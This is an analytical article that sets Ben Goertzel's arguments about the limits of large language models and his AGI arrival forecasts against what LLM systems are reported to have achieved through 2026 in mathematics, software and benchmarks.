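# Ben Goertzel on large language models and the arrival of AGI: his claims, his dates and the record since

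## What did Goertzel claim about large language models, and why?

Ben Goertzel is an AI researcher and entrepreneur, trained as a mathematician, who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). According to the podcast The Jim Rutt Show, he leads the SingularityNET Foundation, which builds decentralised infrastructure for AI; the OpenCog Foundation, home of his AGI project OpenCog Hyperon; and the AGI Society, which runs an annual research conference. Since 2023 he has argued that large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude, can be valuable parts of an AGI but cannot serve as its core. He has nonetheless forecast that AGI will arrive within years.

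AGI means AI that can handle a wide range of tasks, including tasks its makers neither built nor trained it for. The term spread from a volume of research papers that Goertzel edited with Cassio Pennachin, published by Springer in 2005. Goertzel (2023) recalls in *Generative AI vs. AGI* that he settled on the title in discussion with several contributors, including Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. A conference series followed in 2006. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the term in a 1997 article on nanotechnology and international security, but Goertzel's circle learned of this only later.

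Researchers have never agreed on a definition of AGI or a test for it. Goertzel thinks the field can do without an agreed definition, as biology does without one for life. But the lack of agreement makes public claims about AGI hard to judge. George Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that the term once belonged to technical papers and that its meaning has slipped. In September 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither named a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

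A large language model (LLM) is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train it on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the weights to improve its predictions of the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Then they tune it to follow instructions and solve problems. To write an answer, the model predicts a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. Most LLMs use a design called the transformer, which was developed at Google. Its main mechanism, attention, lets the network draw on other tokens in the text according to their relevance to the one it is processing.

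### The thesis and its terms

In a paper dated 20 September 2023, six months after GPT-4's release, Goertzel argued that improving LLM-centred systems step by step is not a workable way to reach human-capable AGI with the computing power that anyone can realistically assemble. He allowed that LLMs might still be a significant component of such an AGI. Because his claim is limited to realistic computing power, it leaves open what next-token prediction could do in principle. He also gave no figure for how much computing power is realistic, so no particular training run could decisively test the claim.

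"LLM-centred system" here means what Goertzel calls a "contemporary interactive large language model", or CILLM. The category includes chatbots, products built on them, and versions fine-tuned for particular behaviour. It also includes hybrids in which the LLM does most of the directing and most of the communication with the user, such as an LLM that hands calculations to Wolfram Alpha, a program that computes answers from curated data and formulas. It excludes hybrids in which the LLM neither supplies most of the intelligence nor coordinates the other parts, and descendants of today's LLMs that have a radically new architecture or learning rule. Goertzel's examples of such descendants are a transformer trained jointly with a large knowledge graph (a network of linked facts) and an LLM trained with a substantially different algorithm in place of backpropagation, the standard method for calculating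 how to adjust each weight.

He conceded that the boundary between an upgraded LLM and a new kind of system was loose, and said that awkward borderline cases did not seem to exist yet. The modest upgrades he expected from LLM companies included long-term memory stores, better planning with external tools, weights that keep updating as new data comes in, and a knowledge graph that the LLM shares with other programs. His own paper comes close to describing borderline cases, because it counts a shared knowledge graph as an upgrade but a jointly trained one as a new kind of system.

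Goertzel's term "human-capable AGI" means a system at least as capable as people on every major dimension of human intelligence. He preferred it to the usual "human-level AGI" because computers already outdo people at some intellectual tasks, such as multiplying large numbers. The first machine to match people on every major dimension would therefore far exceed them at many tasks, so "human-level" would describe it poorly.

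Under these definitions, one lasting weakness keeps a system from counting as human-capable, even if it far surpasses people in other areas, which makes the thesis easier to defend. But every tool, memory and checker that an LLM directs counts as part of the LLM-centred system, so Goertzel cannot dismiss a success because the LLM had help.

He summed up the LLMs of 2023 as "closed-scope" AI. Unlike older narrow AI, which did one job, LLMs do more jobs than any single person could, so they look general. But he argued that these are all jobs people have already demonstrated on the internet. He saw human intelligence as more open-ended, because a century ago nobody had any idea how to do many of the things now shown on the internet. Describing this limit doesn't show why it should last, which takes further argument.

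### A library of special cases

Goertzel's central argument was that LLMs hold knowledge crudely, as a huge repository of special cases, with weights that indicate which earlier cases bear on the present one. He thought such a system could only cleverly recycle what it had seen, and that no amount of "pasting other stuff on top" would change this. People store abstractions, which leave out the details of individual cases and so carry over to new ones.

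Goertzel gave an evolutionary reason for the difference between brains and LLMs in an interview on The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of EP 211*, 14 November 2023). He argued that animals that could anticipate new forms of attack survived better than those that recognised only attacks they had already met. In his account, brains learned to abstract because it helped a body cope with the world, whereas an LLM learns by predicting text.

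The best evidence against the library picture comes from an experiment that Goertzel himself described. Researchers trained a transformer, OthelloGPT, on sequences of moves from the board game Othello without telling it anything about the board. They then successfully trained a separate network to read the position of the pieces from OthelloGPT's internal activity. Neel Nanda later found that a simple linear mapping was enough. OthelloGPT had in effect built a model of the board, which is an abstraction. Goertzel accepted the result but replied that the board is tiny and that the training games cover the relations between its squares very thoroughly. He thought that in messier domains LLMs end up with a patchwork of slightly inconsistent fragments.

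That seems a fair reply, but it changes the argument. If a transformer can form abstractions at all, then the architecture does not forbid them, and the question is how much data and computing power each one takes. Goertzel acknowledged this, saying that abstraction is not the transformer's "superpower" and takes a great deal of repetitive data. He told The Jim Rutt Show that LLMs do sometimes generalise, but that he doubted they would ever do it well enough. He based this on his knowledge of how LLMs work and many hours of experimenting with the models of 2023. That is a reasonable basis for a hunch about how much data and computing power abstraction takes, but it cannot establish how those requirements will change.

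### Likely text and true text

Goertzel also argued that LLMs hallucinate, inventing plausible facts and references, because they are trained to predict likely text. Such a model will tend to produce a truth if it is relevant and common in the training data. If the truth is missing from the data, a falsehood that statistically resembles the data can be just as probable an output. He explained the blandness of much LLM writing in the same way, since the most probable continuation is rarely the most interesting one.

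The argument describes the first stage of training well. It covers less fully the later stages, in which developers reward a model for whole answers that meet a standard other than likelihood. Goertzel noted that OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, to turn GPT-4 into a chatbot. He said it was unclear what would happen if developers trained LLMs on several rewards over several time scales. The mismatch between likelihood and truth was therefore not a fixed property of LLM-centred systems as he had defined them. In 2023 it was still an open question how far rewards could reduce that mismatch, and he did not try to settle it.

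His position on hallucination changed within two months. In the September paper he wrote that curing it thoroughly, within feasible computing power, appeared to require a fundamentally different design that compares hypotheses with reality at a basic level. In November he predicted on The Jim Rutt Show that LLM developers could pretty much solve the problem without any big advance in architecture. One method would be to detect the pattern of internal activity that occurs when a model makes something up. Another, which he had tried, was to ask the same question in many different wordings and see whether the answers agreed.

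He added that such a fix would be great for applications but would not help much in getting to AGI. He argued that people avoid confusing fantasy with fact by modelling their own minds, and that a filter added to an LLM skips that step. But he defined human-capable AGI by what a system can do, and by that standard a filter that stops a model from asserting falsehoods removes a shortfall, however it works. His objection therefore holds only if a system without real self-modelling will fail at something else that people can do. That may be true, but it is a prediction that has to be tested one ability at a time.

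### Compounding errors

Goertzel's argument about long reasoning is the easiest to put into numbers. He wrote that if one step in a chain is plausible nonsense, everything after it will very probably be useless, and that each step an LLM took in 2023 had a decent chance of being nonsense. He gave no figures, so the ones below are illustrative.

Suppose a task takes 50 steps, and a system gets each step right with probability 0.95, independently of the others. The chance that it gets every step right is 0.95^50, or about 0.08, so a system that looks impressive on any single step will usually fail at the whole task. To finish even half the time, it would need to get each step right with probability 0.986.

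Now suppose a checker tests each step before the next one begins. It catches 98% of wrong steps and never rejects a right one, and the system redoes whatever the checker rejects. On any attempt, the probability is 0.95 that the step is right and accepted, and 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.001, that it is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted steps that are right is therefore 0.95 / 0.951, or about 0.99895. The chance that all 50 are right is about 0.95, even though the LLM is no better at any step than it was before. Completing the 50 steps takes fewer than 53 attempts on average. A checker that catches only half of the wrong steps still raises the chance of success from 8% to about 27%.

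The argument rests on an unstated premise that errors pass unnoticed into the next step. Errors don't compound if something catches them, so the conclusion depends on whether a good checker exists for the work at hand. A computer can run a program against tests or verify a formal proof line by line, but it can't as easily judge whether a new idea is worth pursuing. Goertzel gave an example on The Jim Rutt Show. He had asked GPT-4 to develop a piece of unpublished mathematics that he and a colleague had sketched. It did most of this well, but it chose one poor definition and could not recognize the problem, which no obvious metric would have revealed.

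The calculation also assumes that a second attempt has an independent chance of success. If the model makes the same mistake every time, the checker rejects every attempt and the task stalls. Goertzel anticipated this problem, warning that reducing a model's nonsense would not necessarily make it produce more sense, because models often produce nonsense where they have nothing better to offer. This is a stronger point than the compounding of errors, since a checker that rejects wrong answers cannot by itself supply right ones.

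He also reported a technique in which GPT-4 wrote a program to verify each candidate answer to a mathematics problem. Together with other prompting tricks, it raised the score on a standard set of problems from 54% to 84%. He found this promising for practical applications but doubted that it would carry over to real work in science, economics or philosophy. In Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, a 2026 podcast debate, he granted that code interpreters and proof verifiers were giving LLM systems a grounding in reality. He credited this to the added software, which does what the LLM itself does not. That is correct about the components, but under his 2023 definition an LLM that directs a proof verifier is an LLM-centred system, so the grounding counts as part of what such a system can do.

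### Formal limits and external memory

Goertzel also cited theoretical work on what transformers can compute. Michael Hahn showed in 2020 that self-attention cannot handle certain hierarchical structures unless the number of layers or attention heads grows with the input. Deeply nested brackets are a simple example. Matching each closing bracket to its opening one requires tracking a depth that can grow without limit, while a given transformer has a fixed number of layers.

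Goertzel reported a known way round this limitation. In 2023, Dale Schuurmans showed that an existing Google language model, Flan-U-PaLM 540B, could simulate a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer that can run any algorithm) once it had an external memory to read from and write to. He used a set of prompts as the program and didn't change the model's weights.

A system with an LLM at its centre still counts as LLM-centred when external memory is added, so the formal limit does not apply to the systems the thesis is about. Goertzel relied little on that limit anyway. He called the link between these theorems and the practical failures of LLMs fairly indirect, because systems far short of universal computation could perform most of the tasks that LLMs were failing. But a system that can run any algorithm when someone writes the right prompts may still not find the right algorithm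 by itself, so the theory does little to support or weaken the thesis.

### What serves as the hub

By the time the paper appeared, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep neural networks, had called LLMs an "off-ramp" on the road to AGI. Microsoft researchers with early access to GPT-4 had titled their report on it "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel observed that claiming to see sparks of AGI is weaker than claiming to have built one, though still bolder than what research papers usually claim. He replied that what looked like generality was breadth within a closed scope. He also disagreed with LeCun, arguing that LLMs could be useful components of an AGI.

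In the interview with The Jim Rutt Show, Goertzel said that hardly anyone proposes using an LLM alone, and that the disagreement is over which component should be the hub. He described OpenAI as building a system in which a group of LLMs is the hub and calls on other programs, such as an image generator. In Hyperon the hub is a shared store of knowledge, and LLMs feed into it from the edge. He said that "LLM plus plus" will not reach human-level AGI, while "something plus LLM" may get there sooner than a project that ignores LLMs. He expected this view to annoy most of the field, which had split into boosters and detractors of LLMs.

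In Goertzel's view, the hub matters because it determines how the whole system represents its knowledge. He extends the special-cases argument to mixed systems: connecting a program that represents things in language to one that represents them in logic will not automatically combine the strengths of both. They have to be joined through a medium flexible enough to form new representations, as the human cortex does and as he hoped Hyperon's store would. He cited Steven Mithen's book *The Prehistory of Mind*, which traces modern human intelligence to the moment when the brain's capacities for language and toolmaking began to work together. This is an analogy, and Goertzel himself qualified it with an "if". LLM-centred systems already have a common medium in text and code, which can express logic, plans and programs, so his argument needs some measure of how much is lost when everything passes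 through that medium.

Goertzel could also be right about LLMs as hubs but wrong about Hyperon, his own alternative. He named several other routes that he thought could work. One was to add more recurrence to transformers, meaning loops that feed a network's activity back into itself. Another, which he expected from DeepMind, was to train several different neural networks together with no LLM in charge. A third, which Yoshua Bengio's group was exploring, was to pair an LLM with a learner that searches for the most concise description of the data.

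It can be hard to say which part of a system is the hub. Modern coding agents run inside a loop of ordinary software that stores notes, calls tools and determines when to query the model. In the debate with Shapira, Goertzel pointed to the roughly 600,000 lines of leaked code around Anthropic's agent Claude Code, which he called "neural-symbolic hackery" and took as proof that scale is not enough. But his 2023 definition of an LLM-centred system excludes a mixed system only if the LLM is neither the main thinker nor the main coordinator. The LLM still does most of the thinking in a coding agent, so the agent counts as LLM-centred under his definition.

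### The wording from 2022 to 2026

Goertzel's scepticism is older than ChatGPT. The October summary of The Jim Rutt Show's *Currents 072* (2022) lists his reasons for thinking deep neural networks unsuited to human-level AGI. According to the page for TWIML AI's 17 April podcast episode, *Are Large Language Models a Path to AGI?* (2023), he discussed the limits of LLMs and the prospect of combining them with other approaches. The September paper made that position precise. Two months later, he said more loosely that systems like the current LLMs were "not ever" going to become a full human-level AGI, omitting the paper's condition about computing power.

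In 2026, Goertzel again made his claim conditional on resources. He wrote in *OpenBGI is Building its Initial Network*, a post recruiting for his new organisation, that next-token prediction could lead to superhuman intelligence given unlimited resources, but would not with the resources people have. He thought transformers might be a key component but not the main architecture, and placed the truth somewhere between LeCun's view of LLMs as an off-ramp on the road to human-level AI and faith in scaling. He described the LLM to Shapira as an "amazing knowledge oracle" that plugs into the system's primary cognitive loop. He had also claimed in 2023 that LLMs could be a component of AGI but not its hub.

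In the recruiting post, however, he argues mostly against a position that is easier to challenge, the belief that scaling transformers alone will produce AGI. The 2023 thesis also covered LLMs with memory, tools and other incremental improvements, and evidence against pure scaling does not support that wider claim. He still held the wider claim in the debate with Shapira, where he said that adding such things to an LLM "doesn't go far enough".

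Goertzel's view of how close AI was to human-level generality changed more. In 2023 he thought it dubious to raise existential risk in connection with LLMs, which he called "quite far" from human-capable AGI. On 14 September 2026 he wrote in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that people in his field had always expected mass alarm once the technology came close enough to human-level generality, and added, "Well, here we are."

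Goertzel also changed his position on learning. In 2023 he listed updating weights from new data first among the modest tweaks that LLM companies were likely to make. By 2026 he gave its absence as one of his chief reasons for thinking they were on the wrong path. He told Shapira that developers train a model, freeze its weights and then use it, because further training makes a network lose what it learned earlier, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Brains learn and act at the same time. He did not expect backpropagation at larger scale to solve this, and called for better learning algorithms. Whether a solution counts against his thesis therefore depends on the method. If a company gets an LLM to learn continually with ordinary weight updates and an external memory, the result is LLM-centred by his definition and counts against the thesis. If it succeeds by replacing backpropagation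 with something substantially different, the result falls outside that category and doesn't count against the thesis, even though an LLM company built it.

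## Which of the limits he named have LLM systems passed?

Goertzel collected examples of LLM failures in 2023, but he warned in the paper that any particular ability would probably have improved by the time people read about it. He said he was mainly interested in the overall pattern of successes and confusions. One of his examples was out of date before he published. In June 2023 the logician Selmer Bringsjord asked GPT-4 for an integer n such that, if n is prime, every positive integer is prime. Any number that isn't prime will do, since in logic a false statement implies every statement. GPT-4 could not work this out in June, but by September it answered correctly using a plugin that runs code.

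A caveat like this could be used to dismiss any later success as a local fix, so it matters that he also described a pattern in the failures. He wrote that LLM reasoning breaks down as a problem takes more steps, or steps further from the training data. The table compares his most checkable claims with what LLM systems had done by early December 2026.

| What Goertzel said in 2023 | What LLM systems had done by December 2026 | Has the limit fallen? |
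|---|---|---|
| No variation on transformers will reason at PhD research level | Proved the Riemann hypothesis with a mathematician's guidance, refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and settled the invariant subspace problem | Yes, in mathematics |
| LLMs can program only close to their training examples | Ported a 535,000-line project to another language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising | Largely |
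| LLMs recycle what they have seen | Rose from under 1% to 79% on the ARC-AGI-3 test in its standard set-up | Yes for unfamiliar puzzles, undecided for art |
| A thorough cure for false statements needs a different design | Used proof checkers and code tests to catch errors | Only where a program can check the work |
| LLMs lack a lasting memory of their own experience | Carried information between sessions, with weights frozen after training | Partly |
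| LLM agents pursue goals that users give them, while people's goals grow out of their lives | Pursued long and difficult goals that people had set | No |
| LLMs have not shown that they can coordinate a complex robot body | Controlled robots, though erratically by Goertzel's account | Partly |

### Mathematics at research level

In 2023 the evidence came mostly from school and university exercises. Goertzel reproduced a question from the AMC 10, an American high-school contest. The task is to find a number n whose least common multiple with 18 is 180 and whose greatest common divisor with 45 is 15. GPT-4 chose a sensible method but then gave the greatest common divisor of n and 18 as 5, which does not divide 18. On SciBench, a collection of university-level science problems, no LLM system scored above 36%, even with plugins. He thought LLMs would struggle more with harder problems, because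 each one is more unusual and it takes more abstraction to see which earlier knowledge applies. It felt "very intuitively clear" to him that no variation on transformers would reach the human level, which he set at PhD research, but he left open how far short they would fall.

In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had earned perfect scores on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, according to AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got perfect scores, NDTV reported. Solving these hard problems still falls short of research, because the people who set them already know the answers.

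AI systems also produced research results in the same months. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, says the run began in May, when an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and in October it released 706 significant results at once.

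Later that autumn, Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a method whose core an internal Claude model had found with no human input. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables. It held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with n, but the new method is faster than that. OpenAI's AI also refuted the hypothesis.

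On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers the next day. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting to one where two ideas might combine, and he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

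The length of that proof is directly relevant to Goertzel's worry about compounding errors. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, 17 million lines would contain 17 errors on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in 24 million. Nobody could trust such a long chain without a checker, but its length is no longer an objection when there is one.

Length alone doesn't explain the results either. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that settles the invariant subspace problem. The question was whether every bounded linear operator (roughly, every well-behaved linear transformation) on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. An internal model found a counterexample, and a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers, as the blog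 Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026).

In mathematics, the systems have passed the bar he set. The Riemann proof is the best evidence that they can solve hard problems, but a skilled mathematician steered it. The 3-SAT algorithm is better evidence that they can work independently. Goertzel had been somewhat more generous on The Jim Rutt Show, where he said it wouldn't surprise him if GPT-6 could write an average science master's thesis. He thought the next few versions would still fail at original science, which requires several steps in a row that each surprise the experts. The mathematics of 2026 went well beyond a master's thesis. But his bar in the paper also covered "real work in science or economics or philosophy", and a proof in Lean is no evidence about those fields.

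### Software

Goertzel wrote in 2023 that LLMs could design programs only for situations quite close to those in their training data. He thought they understood too little about how procedures affect a world, and instead split a task into pieces and looked for similar pieces they had seen before. He called this method clever but very different from reasoning with a model of the world.

Jarred Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) describes a large counterexample. Bun is a tool for running JavaScript programs, and Sumner ported its roughly 535,000 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. A port suits an LLM because the old program already defines what the new one should do, so this one is better evidence of sustained, consistent work on a huge code base than of original design. But half a million lines have to work together, and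 looking up similar fragments doesn't ensure that they will.

Goertzel also proposed his own milestone, an LLM system that could build a music-recommendation app from a one-sentence request. He argued that this would bring AI a step closer to human-capable AGI, at least in app design. His team had experimented with such an app, which recommends background music for an advert, given a description of the product, the visuals and a few example songs. The LLMs of 2023 were poor at choosing music unaided. Asked for modern classical pieces not by Steve Reich, Llama recommended Steve Reich, and asked for instrumental music, GPT-4 listed Ed Sheeran. For music search, the team therefore used the LLM to translate requests into tags for a separate search engine. Goertzel argued that the general intelligence in such an app came mostly from the people who worked out how to fit the parts together.

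Coding agents now take such requests and write, run and correct the program themselves, and the music app is far smaller than Bun. This counts as progress by his own standard, though it does not contradict him, since he had said that upgraded LLMs might manage it. It is harder to establish whether the songs suit the advert, because a test program can't check that.

### Recycling and invention

The 2023 paper's conclusion makes the broader claim that what LLMs do will always be "a judicious recycling of what they have seen before". ARC-AGI-3 tests part of this claim fairly directly. It puts players in unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions, so they have to discover the rules by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the benchmark in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%.

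By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. His *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. Only the two standard scores can be compared.

A system that could only match stored cases should do badly in unfamiliar environments, so these scores count against the recycling claim. They are weaker evidence than the size of the jump suggests, because developers could train their systems on similar puzzles once the test was public, and because discovering a game's rules does not show an ability to invent a game.

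Goertzel's best-known argument on this point is that a model trained on music up to 1900 "will not invent progressive jazz, neoclassical metal, grunge, acid house", as quoted in Mindplex's *Could generative AI be on the right path to AGI?* (2025). The idea predates ChatGPT. An article from the World Economic Forum (2016) granted that an AI might imitate Beethoven well, but asked whether one trained only on Western music from before his birth in 1770 could produce anything like his work. Its example was a Beethoven piece that stretches sonata form so far that listeners disagree on how many movements it has.

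Mindplex replies that raising a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token, could eventually lead to new styles of music. Most of the output would be unpleasant noise, but listeners would share the occasional interesting piece, which would enter the next model's training data, and this cycle would repeat many times. This is a plausible account of how culture might change when people and AI work together, but it relies on listeners to do the choosing, and Goertzel's claim was about LLMs by themselves. He told The Jim Rutt Show that a world populated by eight billion LLMs, each able to pass a degree at MIT and at a leading music school, would still never produce an Einstein or a Thelonious Monk.

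Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, proposed an experiment to test this. Researchers would train an LLM only on material from before 1930 and, without mentioning any later idea in their prompts, see whether it could help them recreate a major scientific or artistic development from after that date. An advantage of this method is that people already know what there was to find. But much less text survives from before 1930 than modern LLMs train on, so a failure might reflect a shortage of data rather than a limit of the LLM's design. Researchers who know what came next may also steer the model without meaning to.

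The musical version also sets a standard that no single person has met. People took most of a century to get from the music of 1900 to acid house, through many intermediate styles and new electronic instruments. A fair test would ask only for the next step in that development.

Open problems in mathematics are already a test of that kind, since no training data contained the answers. Williams quotes the mathematician Terence Tao as saying in March 2026 that people prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis because a solution should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. It is too early to tell whether Alpöge's proof contains either. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of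 slop". Mathematicians may yet find that the proof combines known ideas on an enormous scale. Goertzel could then still call it recycling, but recycling would no longer be a reason to expect LLMs to fall short of human researchers.

### Truth, memory, goals and robots

His case is stronger outside mathematics and software. In the debate with Shapira he still described LLMs as very bad at grounding their reasoning in observed reality, and said this was partly why they hallucinate. Tools such as proof checkers have removed the problem from some kinds of work, but nothing comparable exists for a summary of a person's career or an account of why a war began.

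Goertzel complained that LLMs keep no lifelong record of events indexed by time, place and their relation to the self. He warned that crudely attaching a memory store would not let a system use it in all the ways that long-term goals require. By 2026 he acknowledged to Shapira that Claude can carry information from one session to another, and that OpenAI's products can too, though he found them "a little flaky". He says LLMs still do not keep changing their weights as they work. If notes alone let an agent improve as much as a person would between the first and hundredth day of a job, the frozen weights would matter less than he thinks.

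Goals are the clearest remaining gap. Goertzel argued in 2023 that human goals emerge from a person's development and circumstances and change over a lifetime, whereas an agent such as AutoGPT, an early program built around GPT-4, takes its goal from the user. In the case of the Riemann proof, Alpöge had been drawn to the problem since his student days, according to MoveTheNeedle.news, and Claude worked on it with him because he had chosen it. But developers have commercial and safety reasons for not wanting a model that picks its own projects, so the absence of such models is weak evidence that LLMs couldn't do so.

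In the 2023 paper, Goertzel reported that transformers trained on recordings of human puppeteers could make humanoid robots move in a strikingly lifelike way. But he wrote that nobody had a working method for using this to plan movements, and that LLMs understood spatial geometry too poorly to help much. In 2026 he listed controlling robots among the things LLMs can do "in their own erratic way". He thereby withdrew the claim that they had shown no competence, but he did not say how good they have become.

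The systems succeeded where Goertzel expected them to fail, at extremely long chains of reasoning and at problems whose solutions nobody had ever written down. The evidence of success is strongest where a computer can check the answer. A commentary in Fortune (2025) had predicted something like this. It noted that developers were demonstrating models that spend more time reasoning mainly on mathematics and coding, where they can generate huge amounts of verified training data, and doubted that the method would work on open-ended problems. After the Riemann proof, Williams similarly suggested that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. Whether a computer can check the answer explains the record of 2026 better than how far a problem is from the training data.

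### Are these the LLMs he meant?

His thesis covers LLM-centred systems, so the successes count against it only if such systems achieved them. Most of the improvements since 2023 clearly fit that category. His definition already included tools that an LLM directs and LLMs tuned by reinforcement learning. In long reasoning, a model writes out many tokens of working before its answer, using the same process of prediction. In a team of agents, several LLMs divide a task between them, so LLMs are still the hub.

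OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the full designs of their strongest models, and the 3-SAT algorithm and the invariant subspace counterexample both came from internal models. Outsiders therefore cannot rule out that one of these models had a radically new architecture or learning rule. If one did, Goertzel could place it outside his category, and he could even count it in his favour if he had recommended the change.

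Secrecy is not evidence that it happened, though, and Goertzel himself has suggested otherwise. In the debate with Shapira, he described current products as frozen LLMs with additions around them and gave Claude and ChatGPT as examples of LLMs. If that description is right, the systems that passed his limits are the kind he meant when he named them.

### Is scaling running out?

In his 2026 recruiting post for OpenBGI, Goertzel makes a narrower claim, that the return on scaling has flattened over the last two generations of models. He writes that ten times as much training compute now brings roughly a twofold improvement on benchmark tasks. He names no benchmark, model or study behind these figures, so they are hard to check.

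A doubling of performance for every tenfold increase in compute doesn't by itself show that progress has flattened. If performance grows as a power of compute, that rate means an exponent of log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A hundred times the compute would then give four times the performance, and a thousand times would give eight. Each doubling takes ten times as much compute as the last, but the exponent stays the same. To show flattening, Goertzel would need to show that the exponent used to be higher. The measure of improvement also matters, because a model that scores 79% cannot double its score, though it can halve its errors.

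ARC-AGI-3 offers a rough test. The score rose from under 1% to 70.3% in eight months, which is more than a seventyfold increase, or just over six doublings. At his rate of compute per doubling, that would take more than a million times as much training compute, and no company's compute grew by anything close to that. The ratio is exaggerated because the starting score was so close to zero, but most of the gain must still have come from something other than larger training runs.

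That supports the narrow claim that scaling alone does not explain recent progress. A speaker at the World Science Festival argued similarly that most of the recent gains came from the "harness", meaning the loops, conditions and Python interpreters that developers put around an LLM. The speaker called this symbolic AI. But Goertzel's 2023 thesis covered LLMs with such a harness, so gains from the harness are evidence against his thesis.

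The post's claim about memory has the same weakness. Goertzel wrote that companies achieve memory across sessions by "hacking scaffolding" rather than by improving the underlying models, but a system with such scaffolding is still LLM-centred. He also wrote that long-horizon reasoning was improving slowly, which is hard to reconcile with an 11-day port of Bun and a 17-million-line proof.

He also doubted that scaling would ever teach a model to follow a complex molecular interaction over several sessions and predict how it would behave under new conditions. The mathematics and software results do not bear on this example. Checking such a prediction requires a laboratory experiment, which is far slower and more expensive than running a proof through Lean.

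## When did he say AGI would arrive, and has it?

Despite his doubts about LLMs, Goertzel has since 2023 mostly predicted that human-level AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2030. He gave some of these dates on The Jim Rutt Show in 2023 and in *AGI in 3 to 8 years*, a conversation with the journalist John Koetsier in early 2024. Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'* reports what he told a summit in Panama City in March 2024. In 2026 he made one forecast in the article *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI* and another in his recruiting post for OpenBGI.

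| Date | Where | His words | What he forecast | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 2007 | Talks he recalled in the debate with Shapira | "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try" | Human-level AGI by about 2017 | Conditional on a serious effort |
| 14 November 2023 | The Jim Rutt Show | "Maybe 60-40 instead of 50-50" | AGI within five years | About 60% |
| Early 2024 | Koetsier | "three to eight years from that" | AGI equal to "a really smart human on their best day" | A range without odds |
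| 1 March 2024 | Panama summit, reported by Live Science | "quite plausible we could get to human-level AGI" in three to eight years | Human-level AGI, likeliest in 2029 or 2030, possibly in 2027 | "could be wrong" |
| 26 January 2026 | *Nine Predictions* | "My best guess places the breakthrough in 2027-28" | Human-level AGI | 2026 "possible, not probable"; no odds for 2027–28 |
| 2026 | Debate with Shapira | "we might beat 2029 by a couple of years" | Human-level AGI in 2029, perhaps in 2027 or 2032 | An unspecified margin of error |
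| About May 2026 | Goertzel's OpenBGI post | "as soon as 12-18 months from now" | Human-level AGI, though it could "easily" take 36–48 months | No odds |

In 2025 he spoke more about what the systems lacked. That August he wrote an essay praising OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro as "a remarkable technical achievement" but denying that it had human-like creativity, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it’s still nowhere near real AGI*.

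Goertzel's recent forecasts have brought AGI closer as the years pass, whereas AGI forecasts have a reputation for staying the same number of years away. In March 2024 he thought AGI was most likely to arrive in five or six years, and by the time of the debate with Shapira his central date, 2029, was three years off. But within 2026 his emphasis varied with the audience. He gave his shortest timescale in a post urging executives and investors to join his organisation before a window closes, so he had a reason to stress the near end of the range.

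### How the Panama remark became a superintelligence forecast

The table covers only AGI. In Panama, Goertzel treated superintelligence as a later step and loosely defined it as an AI with the cognitive and computing power of all human civilisation. He said it could follow "within a few years" of human-level AGI, unless the AGI held back its own development out of caution. Even his earliest date for AGI therefore implied superintelligence around 2030, or in the early 2030s if AGI arrived on his most likely dates.

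Several headlines merged AGI with superintelligence. Live Science put "2027" and "super intelligence" in the same headline, although its article gives 2027 as the earliest date for AGI. Al-Sibai's Futurism headline, *Artificial Superintelligence Could Arrive by 2027, Scientist Predicts*, applied the date directly to superintelligence, although the article also reports 2029 or 2030 as likelier for human-level AI. Felton (2024) did the same with 2029 in *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super-Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029*. His article says AGI could come "as early as 2029", which presents one of Goertzel's likeliest years as his earliest.

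### Why he expects it soon

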